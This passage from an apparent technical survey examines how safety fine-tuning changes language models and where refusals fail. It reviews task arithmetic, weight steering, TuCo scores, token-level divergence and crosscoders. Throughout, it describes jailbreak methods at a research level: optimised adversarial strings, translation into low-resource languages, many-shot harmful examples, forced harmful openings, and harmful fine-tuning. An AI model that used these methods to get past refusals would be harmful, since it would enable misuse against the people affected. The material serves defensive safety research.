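| Add French and maths | (0.02, 0.02, −0.04) | (0.52, −0.18, 0.06) |

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced that model's toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left toxic outputs at 4.8%, so the effect came from the vector's direction and not its size.

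Adding task vectors also worked well. A model made by adding the vectors for two image classification tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned separately on each task. A model combining all eight tasks kept 91.2%.

Task vectors can even improve performance on a kind of input that has no training data. Ilharco and colleagues built a vector for sketches of lions from three others:

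τ_sketched lion = τ_sketched dog + (τ_photographed lion − τ_photographed dog)

Across four such groups of images, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points, about as much as training on 100 labelled examples would. A developer might try to extend refusals from English to Welsh in the same way, but would first have to know that safety training hadn't carried over to Welsh.

### What later work confirmed and limited

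*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that task arithmetic depends on "weight disentanglement", the ability to adjust a model's weights for one task independently of the others. Real models have this property only partly.

For example, Khan and colleagues merged four specialist versions of Laya, the small multiple-choice model whose embeddings mostly stayed unchanged in fine-tuning. Adding all four task vectors at a quarter of their strength kept 52% of the specialists' gains. Adding them at full strength kept 42%, and general accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. Training one model on all the data together produced more than 100% of those gains.

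Results for large language models are also modest. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) used six methods to merge public fine-tuned versions of four Llama and Qwen models. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and the individual fine-tuned versions, generally by less than 1%.

Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, and suggested that this lets them combine with little interference. Later evidence shows that near-orthogonality isn't enough to prevent interference. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) reports that the main directions of a reasoning vector and an instruction-following vector barely overlap, yet a model that combines the two may still fail to mark the end of its reasoning correctly.

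In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with two safety behaviours. They trained one copy of a small Gemma model to grade how harmful medical prompts were, and another to refuse jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). The cosine between the two task vectors was only 0.011. They then merged the copies using four methods.

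| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Merged models | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% |

Merging preserved the model's refusal behavior but not its grading ability. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this mainly to the refusal vector being four to five times larger than the grading vector in every layer. But when they retrained the refusal model on as few examples as the grading model, three of the four merging methods still produced models that graded correctly at most 10.5% of the time. The fourth produced a model that graded correctly 20.0% of the time but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks.

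The low scores don't prove that the merged models could no longer recognise harm. The original Gemma scored 0.3%, while guessing among the four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so a model probably also fails this test if it refuses or answers in the wrong format. The experiment does show that a model can learn to refuse without learning to grade harm, and vice versa, so safety training can take hold for only some safety behaviours in the same model.

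### Refusing harmful questions that look like maths problems

An ordinary task vector mixes the intended behaviour with everything else in the training data, such as its topics and style. A method called contrastive weight steering tries to remove the mixture by subtracting one fine-tuned model from another:

1. A model answers a set of simple questions under an instruction to show some trait, such as flattering the user. It then answers them again under an instruction to show the opposite trait.
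2. Researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, leaving out the instructions.
3. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, w = θ₊ − θ₋, and add a multiple of w to the model they want to steer.

Changes that both copies share, such as those due to the questions' topics, should largely cancel. Activation steering instead leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations each time the model runs.

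In work on contrastive weight steering, researchers tested whether refusals would spread to an unfamiliar kind of request. They trained a model never to refuse questions from GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems. Its training to refuse harmful requests used only a narrow set of extremely harmful questions. They then tested it on GSMDanger, a set of harmful questions that read like GSM8k problems. One might ask how many forged banknotes a gang could print in a week.

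GSMDanger sets two lessons against each other, because its questions look like the ones the model learned always to answer but ask for the kind of help it learned to refuse. The researchers compared three ways of using the refusal examples:

- Mixed training, which includes them alongside the maths problems, worked on GSMDanger to an extent that surprised the researchers.
- Weight steering, which turns them into a direction in weight space, also worked.
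- Activation steering, which turns the same examples into a direction in activation space, did not.

The mixed training data contained maths problems and harmful questions, but no harmful questions phrased as maths problems. The model still learned to refuse many harmful questions phrased that way, which is evidence that not every type of input missing from the training data is a blind spot.

The comparison also shows that the training data alone is not enough to predict where refusals will spread. Weight steering and activation steering used the same refusal examples but had different results on the same unfamiliar questions, so an analyst who knew exactly which inputs the training data lacked would still have to test the model on them.

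Weight steering also generalized better than activation steering in tests of other traits. When the researchers steered how much models flatter, activation steering had surprisingly little effect on questions unlike the training examples, while weight steering was better at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. They suggest that weight arithmetic works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds almost linearly to the change.

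The tasks were simple and controlled, and the researchers tried only one method of activation steering. A harmful maths problem in English is also fairly close to the harmful English questions used in training. Refusals may not spread as easily to a rare language or a cipher.

### Does a large change mark an important one?

The size of a weight change is a doubtful guide to where safety training took hold, because a training stage that changes the weights only slightly can still affect safety. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that a supervised fine-tuning vector was about 30 times larger than a reinforcement learning vector. Preference training also changed the weights far less than supervised fine-tuning did in OLMo 2 1B, and in the related Olmo 3 it raised the rate of unsafe answers.

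Khan and colleagues tested the idea directly on Laya. They started with a plain fine-tuned model and four specialists, each trained on one additional kind of example. They then copied one part of a specialist's weights into the plain model and measured how much of the specialist's improvement the plain model gained. In the table, 0% means no better than the plain model and 100% means as good as the specialist.

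| Specialist skill | Output heads only | Top 7 layers | Upper 14 layers | Lower 14 layers and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling misleading option names | 0% | 5% | 72% | 78% |
| Using a new set of labels for staff requests | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Ignoring instructions planted in a text | 0% | 0% | 22% | 44% |
| Reading texts padded with filler | −1% | −1% | 19% | 98% |

The output heads, which turn the network's activations into scores for the answer options, contain 6.3% of the model's weights but accounted for 49–52% of the squared weight change between the plain model and a specialist. They would stand out most on a map of the size of weight changes, yet changing only the heads preserved none of the specialist's gains. Changing the lower layers and embeddings while leaving the heads as they were in the plain model preserved 44–100% of the gains.

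The learning rate probably explains the mismatch. Khan and colleagues trained the heads at 0.0001 and the rest of the network at 0.000025. If every weight moved in proportion to its learning rate, the squared change per weight would be 16 times as large in the heads as in the rest of the network. The heads would then account for about 52% of the total squared change, close to the measured share, even if they had learned nothing useful.

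Much of the rest of the change was noise. The difference between a specialist and the plain model was only 1.0–1.1 times as large as the difference between two plain models that varied only in random seed. Khan and colleagues compared specialists across seeds and estimate that the additional training data accounts for only about 3% of a specialist vector's squared length. The estimate is rough because it is based on cosines of 0.02 to 0.04, and a control comparison of unrelated vectors also gave 0.02.

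The gains don't divide neatly between layers either. For misleading option names, each half of the network kept most of the improvement on its own (78% and 72%), so it makes little sense to attribute the skill to just one half.

Laya is a clear case in which the largest changes were not the important ones, but these results don't show which layers matter for refusals in a large language model. Laya is small, doesn't write text, and learned from synthetic data. The only skill close to safety is ignoring planted instructions, and the 44% figure for that skill is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11–80%.

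### Maps of the layers that safety training changed

The safety training method PreSafe provides a map of where safety training took hold in larger models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced it for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. PreSafe trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. An additional output, used only during training, must predict from the model's activations whether the request calls for a refusal.

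Chen and colleagues measured the relative change PreSafe made to each weight matrix in two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and averaged the results by layer and type of matrix. The matrices that carry activations into the feedforward networks changed most, particularly in the deeper layers, and the attention matrices changed less. The researchers conclude that PreSafe selectively adjusts particular feedforward pathways.

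The map shows only that these matrices changed most in proportion to their original size. Chen and colleagues did not transplant the changed layers to see whether they produced the refusals. They also did not compare the map with one from fine-tuning on harmless data, which might produce much the same pattern.

The map also contains no information about inputs. The training data had about 5,000 harmful requests, written in English by a language model and mostly one or two sentences long. A reader couldn't tell from a layer-by-layer average that the requests were all in English or that long ones were missing. PreSafe lowered the rate at which six models failed to refuse requests in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, from 51–64% to 14–25%. The map doesn't show which requests still succeed or what they have in common.

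Chen and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model with ordinary fine-tuning, without the additional output. It failed to refuse 53.6% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 18.8% for the full method. As with GSMDanger, how the model learned from the training examples strongly affected which unfamiliar requests it refused.

Swapping activations gives more direct evidence of a layer's role than measuring weight changes does. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes running the same text through the base and tuned models, then replacing one layer's activations in one model with those from the other. If the swap changes the model's preference for the better answer, that layer's activations helped cause the preference.

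*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses a similar test on a model that had become less likely to refuse after harmless fine-tuning. It measures how strongly a model favours refusing over complying, then calculates the share of the difference that a swap restores:

share restored = (score after swap − score of weakened model) / (score of safe model − score of weakened model)

Swapping in the safe model's final-layer activation restored 96.9%. The method itself partly explains this high figure, because the final activation carries the results of all earlier layers and almost completely determines the next token. The result therefore doesn't show that the final layer's weights caused the problem.

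Directions within the weight difference are no easier to link to safety than layers are. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the strongest directions of the difference between the base and tuned versions of five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the tuned models further, on either maths or harmful examples, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along those directions. For both kinds of training, this preserved more of the training's effect than keeping a random part of the same size. Any training seems to have a large effect along the strongest directions. They also found no single layer that separated safety from general learning.

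### One direction for every input

Adding a task vector scaled by λ changes the model's weights in the same way for every input. Its effect still differs between inputs, because it changes a layer's output by λΔWh, where ΔW is the task vector's part for that layer and h is the activation the layer receives.

The same task vector can strongly affect an English request and barely affect a Welsh one, whereas standard activation steering adds the same vector for every input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) connects the two methods by treating activation steering as a first-order approximation of a weight update, and bounds the approximation's error.

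Increasing λ may strengthen refusals in general, but it doesn't show where they were missing. Even a vector made only from safety training has this limitation, because its effect on a request in Welsh depends on activations the model computes only when it processes the request.

Contrastive weight directions can also help monitor training, with the same limitation. Researchers built a direction for "evil" behaviour and measured its cosine similarity with the weight changes from other training runs. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished models trained on data that causes broad misbehaviour from models trained on control data. This did not require finding a prompt on which a model misbehaved. But the result is a single number for the whole model, so a model that refuses slightly less often everywhere could score the same as one that refuses reliably in English and never in Welsh.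 A researcher would have to run prompts in both languages to tell them apart.

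## On which inputs does the tuned model still behave like its base?

If a tuned model processes a harmful request in nearly the same way as its base, safety training probably had little effect on how it handles that request. Researchers have compared the two models on individual inputs, both layer by layer inside the network and token by token at the output.

### Tuning Contribution

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, introduced a score called Tuning Contribution (TuCo), which estimates how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a single prompt. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the method can split each addition into a base part and a fine-tuning part:

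1. Run the prompt through the tuned model and save the activations that enter each layer.
2. Feed the same activations to the matching layer of the base model.
3. Subtract the base layer's output from the tuned layer's output.
4. At the last token of the prompt, add up the base outputs from all layers to get P, and add up the differences to get F.
5. Compute the ratio:

TuCo = ‖F‖₁ / (‖P‖₁ + ‖F‖₁)

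Here ‖F‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of F's entries. The score is 0 if the differences sum to zero and approaches 1 if they are much larger than the base outputs. The split is exact because the tuned model's final activation equals its starting embedding plus P plus F. The split takes about as much computation as running the prompt through two models.

In this invented example, the model has two layers and its activations have two entries:

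| | Base layer's output | Tuned layer's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 2 | (2, 1.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Sum | (5, 2.5) | | (1.5, 1) |

The base outputs have a total size of 7.5 and the differences 2.5, so TuCo is 2.5 / (7.5 + 2.5) = 0.25.

A low score doesn't mean that the computation is unchanged. If the second layer's difference had been (−1, 0), the differences would have cancelled and TuCo would have been zero, even though both layers had changed. The score can also fall because the base outputs grew. With the original differences but base outputs of total size 22.5, TuCo would be 0.10.

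The base layers in this calculation also receive activations that fine-tuning has already altered. In the earlier example of a layer whose response rose from 1 to 1.23, the original weights produced 1.2 of the new response because their input had changed. TuCo would assign all 1.2 to the base, so it understates the effect of fine-tuning when a small early change makes later layers respond quite differently.

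Running each model separately and comparing their final activations is simpler than computing TuCo, but Nuti and colleagues found that the two methods can give different results. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts with a growing number of questions answered "No", followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, TuCo at first rose while the score based on final activations fell. They interpret the rise as growing activity in the parts of the model that fine-tuning created, even though the next token no longer changed.

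They also prove a bound that links the two approaches:

‖x_tuned − x_base‖₁ ≤ L M (1 + B)ᴸ β / (1 − β)

The left side is the distance between the two models' final activations. L is the number of layers, M limits the size of a base layer's output, and B limits how much a base layer can magnify a change in its input. β is the largest value of the ratio at any layer, computed over all tokens. If β is zero, the two models have the same final activations. For larger values the bound is very loose, since with 32 layers and B = 1 the factor (1 + B)ᴸ is over 4 billion. The bound also doesn't apply directly to TuCo, which uses only the last token and the total after the final layer.

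Changing the size of the fine-tuning part gives better evidence that it matters. Nuti and colleagues multiplied every layer's difference by a factor α between 0.75 and 1.25 while the model ran. This changed how often models agreed with statements about politics, religion and morality, as well as their scores on exam questions. The tests did not include harmful requests, so they don't show that enlarging the fine-tuning part would restore a missing refusal.

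### Tests on chats, languages and attacks

As a first check, Nuti and colleagues measured TuCo on conversations from a dataset made for training helpful and harmless assistants, and on excerpts from web pages. TuCo was higher on the conversations. The AUC for telling the two apart by TuCo was between 0.89 and 1.0 for eight of the nine models, and 0.63 for Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 7B.

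They then translated harmful requests from English into Japanese, Hungarian, Swahili and Malayalam. The table shows how often a request in the language at the top of the column had a higher TuCo than one in Malayalam or Swahili. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and a value below 0.5 means the Malayalam and Swahili requests usually scored higher.

| Model | English | Japanese | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
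| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

English scored higher in every model, and in six of the seven the separation was nearly complete. The other two columns are much less consistent. In Gemma, a Japanese request scored lower than a Malayalam or Swahili one 88% of the time. In Zephyr, the order reversed for both Japanese and Hungarian.

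Two other kinds of attack lowered TuCo. One adds a string that a computer search has optimised to prevent refusals. The AUC for telling requests with these strings from the same requests without them was 0.78 to 1.0 in four models and 0.65 in Zephyr. (The results table labels the two groups the other way round, which would mean the strings raised TuCo, but the paper's text describes a decrease.) The other attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers. In both Llama 2 models and Gemma, TuCo fell steadily as the number of examples grew. In Llama 3 8B it fell only up to 13 examples, by which point the model was already giving many harmful answers.

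In the test most relevant to finding blind spots, Nuti and colleagues checked whether TuCo was lower when an attack succeeded. They combined harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and harmful requests with optimised strings. They sampled eight short answers to each prompt and counted an attack as successful if at least two answers were not refusals.

| Model | Success rate with optimised strings | AUC |
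|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 7.4% | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.1% | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 85.1% | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.4% | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.0% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 0.51 |

In four of the six models, successful attacks usually had lower TuCo than other prompts. We can conclude little from Llama 3 8B because almost no attack on it succeeded, but the result for Vicuna 13B was weak even though many attacks succeeded.

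These figures probably overstate how well TuCo separates successful attacks from failed ones. According to the appendix, the comparison group contains every harmless prompt as well as the failed attacks, so part of the AUC may come from telling ordinary questions apart from harmful requests with odd strings added. A stricter test would compare only successful and failed attacks that use the same kind of string. The software also identified refusals by searching for phrases, including ordinary ones such as "However," and "Please note that", so it could mistake a harmful answer for a refusal.

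### Missing training or unusual input?

Nuti and colleagues suggest that developers could use TuCo to find inputs where fine-tuning has less impact and then adjust the training data. This would work best if a low score meant that post-training had missed that kind of input. But inputs that post-training missed are often unusual in other ways, which might also affect their TuCo scores.

The language results fit both explanations. In Llama 2 13B, the scores followed each language's share of the web: English (50.5%), then Japanese (4.7%), Hungarian (0.4%), and finally Swahili and Malayalam (below 0.1%). Web share is a better guide to how much of a language the model met in pretraining than to what its post-training contained. A Malayalam request could have a low score because post-training included no Malayalam, or because the base model had never learned to represent Malayalam well. (Why some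 languages are less safe than others is a separate question, taken up later.)

The results for Vicuna make the first explanation less convincing. Nuti and colleagues include Vicuna among the safety-tuned models in their attack experiments, but their appendix lists it as trained only to follow instructions. TuCo still perfectly separated English prompts from Malayalam and Swahili ones on this model. TuCo therefore can't be specific to safety training, and a low score on a harmful request may have nothing to do with missing refusal examples.

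Neither explanation predicts the reversal in Gemma. Japanese is far more common online than Malayalam or Swahili, and Gemma's post-training probably contained at least as much of it. How the tokenizer splits each script might matter, or the base part of the ratio might be unusually large for Japanese. Reporting the sizes of P and F separately for each language would help settle this.

Prompt length does not seem to be the whole explanation. Adding examples of harmful answers to a prompt lowered TuCo in Llama 2 7B, while adding examples of refusals at first raised it. Both kinds of prompt are long and repetitive, so the content of the examples must have made a difference.

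A researcher could separate the two explanations by choosing two languages that the base model predicts equally well, fine-tuning the model on data containing only one of them, and comparing the scores. The Allen Institute's open models would suit this test. Nuti and colleagues did not vary the training data this way, so they can show where fine-tuning has a smaller measured effect but not why.

### A safety change that some harmful inputs do not trigger

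Jain and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language may explain the low scores on attacks. In their models of about three million weights, safety training added a small transformation to the feedforward layers. This transformation responded strongly to unsafe inputs but only weakly to safe inputs and successful attacks.

When this transformation acts on an activation, it pushes the result in directions that the layer's original weights barely produce. Unsafe inputs therefore end up in a separate cluster, which later layers can turn into a refusal. Jain and colleagues measured the separation by comparing an input's activation a with the average activations for unsafe and safe inputs:

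τ = ‖a − average unsafe activation‖ − ‖a − average safe activation‖

The result is negative when an input is closer to the unsafe average and positive when it is closer to the safe average. The gap between safe and unsafe inputs was widest in the deeper layers, and stronger safety training widened it. The same clusters appeared in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Successful attacks produced activations much closer to those of safe inputs, which explains the weak response. After preference training at the higher of two learning rates, 96.1% of the model's output tokens matched the harmful instruction when the instruction used a task word omitted from safety training, compared with 11.8% when the word had been included.

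On this account, whether the tuned model refuses a harmful request depends mainly on whether the request's activation resembles those of the harmful requests in training. A Welsh request for a forged prescription might produce nearly the same activation as an English one and trigger a refusal, even if safety training contained no Welsh. An English request in an odd format might produce a different activation and fail to trigger a refusal, even though training had covered every word in it.

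This would explain why TuCo is low on successful attacks. If a harmful input doesn't trigger the safety transformation, the tuned layers' outputs are closer to the base layers' outputs. Jain and colleagues also found that scaling the weight change beyond its trained size made a model with ordinary safety fine-tuning more resistant to attacks, and the model still answered safe inputs correctly. The transformation must therefore have had some effect on the attacks, but too little to produce a refusal.

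Jain and colleagues isolated the change from safety training in their small models, while TuCo measures the effect of all post-training. An ordinary chat can have a high TuCo because instruction training affects it strongly, even if safety training doesn't. A harmful request could also have a high TuCo if the tuned model complied in the style of a helpful assistant, which its base would never have used, so TuCo would miss this kind of gap in safety training.

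### The difference fades along a reply

Output comparisons measure how differently the two models predict each next token. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal:

KL(tuned ‖ base) = Σᵥ p_tuned(v) × log( p_tuned(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This invented example uses only three possible tokens at each position:

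| Position in the reply | Token | Base | Tuned | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
| | "The" | 0.30 | 0.03 | |
| | "I" | 0.20 | 0.95 | |
| Twentieth | "then" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| | "and" | 0.30 | 0.31 | |
| | "next" | 0.20 | 0.21 | |

The tuned model gives "I", which might begin a refusal, a much higher probability than any other token at the first position, but its predictions at the twentieth position are almost identical to the base model's.

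Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in real models. They had a compromised version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They then ran these answers through the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and measured the KL divergence between the two versions at every token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a divergence of about 1.8 near the start of the reply and 0.5 further on.

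The tuned model behaves much more like its base when a harmful request is followed by the first half of a harmful answer than when it gets the request alone. Users rarely reach this point because the tuned model normally refuses at once. The tuned Llama 2 began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests it was given.

The opening words have a large effect on the rest of the answer, even in a model with no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could make them look safe by changing little more than the first words.

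When Qi and colleagues made the tuned models begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer. This is stronger evidence than the falling KL divergence, because later tokens are often easier to predict from what came before, so two models might agree more there even if safety training had missed nothing.

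Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately never produces a harmful opening, so it is never penalized for continuing one.

Bach and colleagues instead argue that the training signal weakens along the reply, because later tokens depend on longer chains of computation and influence fewer other predictions. They give a formula for the gradient's size at each position but don't report measuring it. A simpler explanation is that the error shrinks, because after "I cannot" even the base model predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well.

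Qi and colleagues observed a similar effect in the opposite direction when they fine-tuned the safe Llama 2 model on 100 harmful answers. The error and the gradient were both largest at the first few tokens. After six training steps, the success rate of harmful requests had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions had changed most at the start of the reply.

If gaps in the data are the cause, adding the missing examples should help. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which made it differ more from its base at later positions. When Bach and colleagues tested this approach on Llama 2 7B, the success rate of forced harmful openings fell from 23.0% to 0.8%. The success rate of attacks with optimised strings fell from 51.0% to 1.6%, although the 51.0% figure varied widely between runs. The comparison with the base pointed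 to a kind of input that safety training had missed, and training on such inputs largely fixed the problem.

### Tokens that the tuned model favours

KL divergence reduces the difference at each position to one number, so it doesn't show which tokens are responsible. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for the tokens that a safety-tuned model favours more than its base does. They had the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B answer harmful questions, then ran both versions on the answers. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference in probability over all questions and positions:

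d(v) = average of ( p_tuned(v) − p_base(v) )

The 50 tokens with the highest values included "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma. The researchers tested whether these tokens mattered by changing their logits as the model answered harmful prompts, and comparing the results with those of the same changes to 50 random tokens.

| Change to the 50 tokens | Harmful answers, favoured tokens | Harmful answers, random tokens |
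|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raise their logits by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block them completely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Making the favoured tokens more likely nearly eliminated harmful answers. Doing the same with random tokens did not, so the effect depended on which tokens were chosen. Blocking the favoured tokens had a much smaller effect, so the model must have had other ways to avoid harmful answers.

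Wang and colleagues don't make clear which version of the model they changed. They call it Qwen2.5-7B, the name they use for the base elsewhere in the paper. If it was the base, the first result mostly repeats the finding that a base model becomes safe once it starts to refuse, and the second gives little evidence about how the tuned model refuses. They also don't report whether the answers still made sense when the model strongly favoured words such as "I" and "cannot" at every step.

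The list describes the average over many prompts, so it can't show which inputs safety training missed. For each harmful request, a researcher could instead add up the probabilities of the listed tokens at the start of the reply. A low total would suggest the model is unlikely to refuse that request, though sampling a few answers would show this more directly.

### Tokens that the base model favours

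Bach and colleagues take the opposite approach. They define a "base-favoured token" as one to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does, and treat such tokens as signs of incomplete safety training. They compared harmful requests with a forced compliant opening against ordinary instructions:

| Position in the reply | Harmful requests | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
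| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| Sixteenth token onwards | 35 | 25 |

Each entry is a count of base-favoured tokens. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting marks or common words, and few were harmful in themselves. Bach and colleagues conclude that safety training only partly shifted the model's general writing habits.

This interpretation is flawed because any change in the probabilities creates base-favoured tokens. Probabilities add up to one, so if the tuned model raises some, it must lower others. In the invented table of three-token vocabularies, "Sure" and "The" are base-favoured at the first position because training taught the model to begin with "I" instead. Training hardly affected the twentieth position, which has only one base-favoured token, but it would have none if training had changed nothing there.

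A high count alone doesn't show that safety training missed an input. Counts are highest at the start of the reply, where training changed the model most, as measured by KL divergence. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to competition between the base and tuned models' preferences, and the later ones to weak training. If they are right, a high count can result from either a large change or a small one.

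The comparison between harmful and ordinary prompts has other weaknesses. Only the harmful prompts had forced openings, so the openings could explain the higher counts, rather than the harmful content. The main text also describes comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, an earlier release with its own base. If so, some of the difference may have nothing to do with post-training, as with the OLMo 2 checkpoint that had an unexpected parent. This mismatch affects both kinds of prompt, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes the counts hard to attribute to safety training. For the training experiments, the appendix lists the correct base for each tuned model.

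### Can training on these tokens repair a model?

Bach and colleagues first tried an intervention that leaves the weights unchanged. As the tuned model wrote its answer, they lowered the logit of each base-favoured token in proportion to the difference between the models:

new logit = tuned logit − α × (base logit − tuned logit)

In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate of forced four-token openings from 47.5% to 0.2%, while scores on most general tests changed by no more than one or two points. The formula exaggerates an existing difference, so its success suggests that even after a harmful opening, the tuned model is still slightly more likely than its base to give a safe answer. As in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, enlarging a weak effect of safety training was enough to change the outcome. Developers can also exaggerate differences between models to search for rare failures.

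This intervention requires both models to run at once, so the researchers developed a training method called targeted completion. It has two parts:

1. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the tuned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. This teacher exaggerates the effect of post-training by 20%.
2. On 330 harmful examples, the training adds a penalty for the 100 tokens that the base model favours most. The penalty is the sum of their squared logits.

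The training data also included 5,000 maths problems to preserve general ability. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after the repair. In the first test, the researchers forced the model to begin its answers compliantly. In the second, they fine-tuned it on harmless instructions, which often weakens refusals.

| Model | Forced opening, before | After | Harmless fine-tuning, before | After |
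|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9 | 44.3 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 |

These are large improvements, and scores on five tests of general ability changed by at most 1.2 points. With a forced opening, Qwen3 8B also discussed safety and ended safely in 196 of its 384 answers, up from 9. Qwen2.5 7B remained much weaker than the others, giving a harmful answer 44% of the time.

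It is less clear that penalising base-favoured tokens caused the gains, because Bach and colleagues did not test the penalty without the exaggerated teacher or penalise random tokens as a control. The method selects 100 tokens at every position, however small the difference between the models, so it penalises positions that safety training changed thoroughly as well as those it missed.

Despite its name, the penalty may not suppress base-favoured tokens. It penalises squared logits, which pulls them towards zero, lowering positive logits but raising negative ones. After the repair, base-favoured tokens became more frequent in all four models. Bach and colleagues regard this as confirmation that the penalty reached its targets, but suppression should have made these tokens less frequent.

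On Llama 2 7B, the simpler training by Qi and colleagues worked almost as well as targeted completion. It reduced harmful answers after a forced opening to 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for targeted completion, and the two methods tied at 4.4% after harmless fine-tuning. The simpler method requires knowing only that the model has never learned to stop partway through a harmful answer, and it uses no list of base-favoured tokens.

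## Can crosscoders show which concepts safety training left alone?

TuCo and KL divergence reduce each prompt to a score, which doesn't show what the tuned model detected in one request and missed in another. A crosscoder breaks the activations of both models into a shared list of concepts and estimates how strongly each model represents each concept. In principle, an analyst could use these estimates to find the concepts that safety training left unchanged.

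### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept, such as French text or a request for a summary. The version that Lindsey and colleagues introduced for comparing two models works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at the same layer and token, h_base and h_tuned.
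2. An encoder reads both activations and gives each latent j a strength fⱼ, which is zero for most latents. The same strengths apply to both models.
3. Two decoders rebuild the activations. Each latent has one vector for the base model and another for the tuned model:

ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base

ĥ_tuned = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,tuned + b_tuned

4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders over millions of tokens to reduce a loss:

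loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + μ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,tuned‖)

The vectors b_base and b_tuned are constants. The first two terms of the loss measure how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The last term, an L1 penalty, adds an amount for each active latent in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its two vectors. This encourages the crosscoder to describe each activation with few latents, and μ sets the weight of the penalty.

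If a concept matters only to the tuned model, its base vector does nothing useful and the penalty shrinks it to zero. The lengths of the two vectors should therefore show which model uses the concept:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖))

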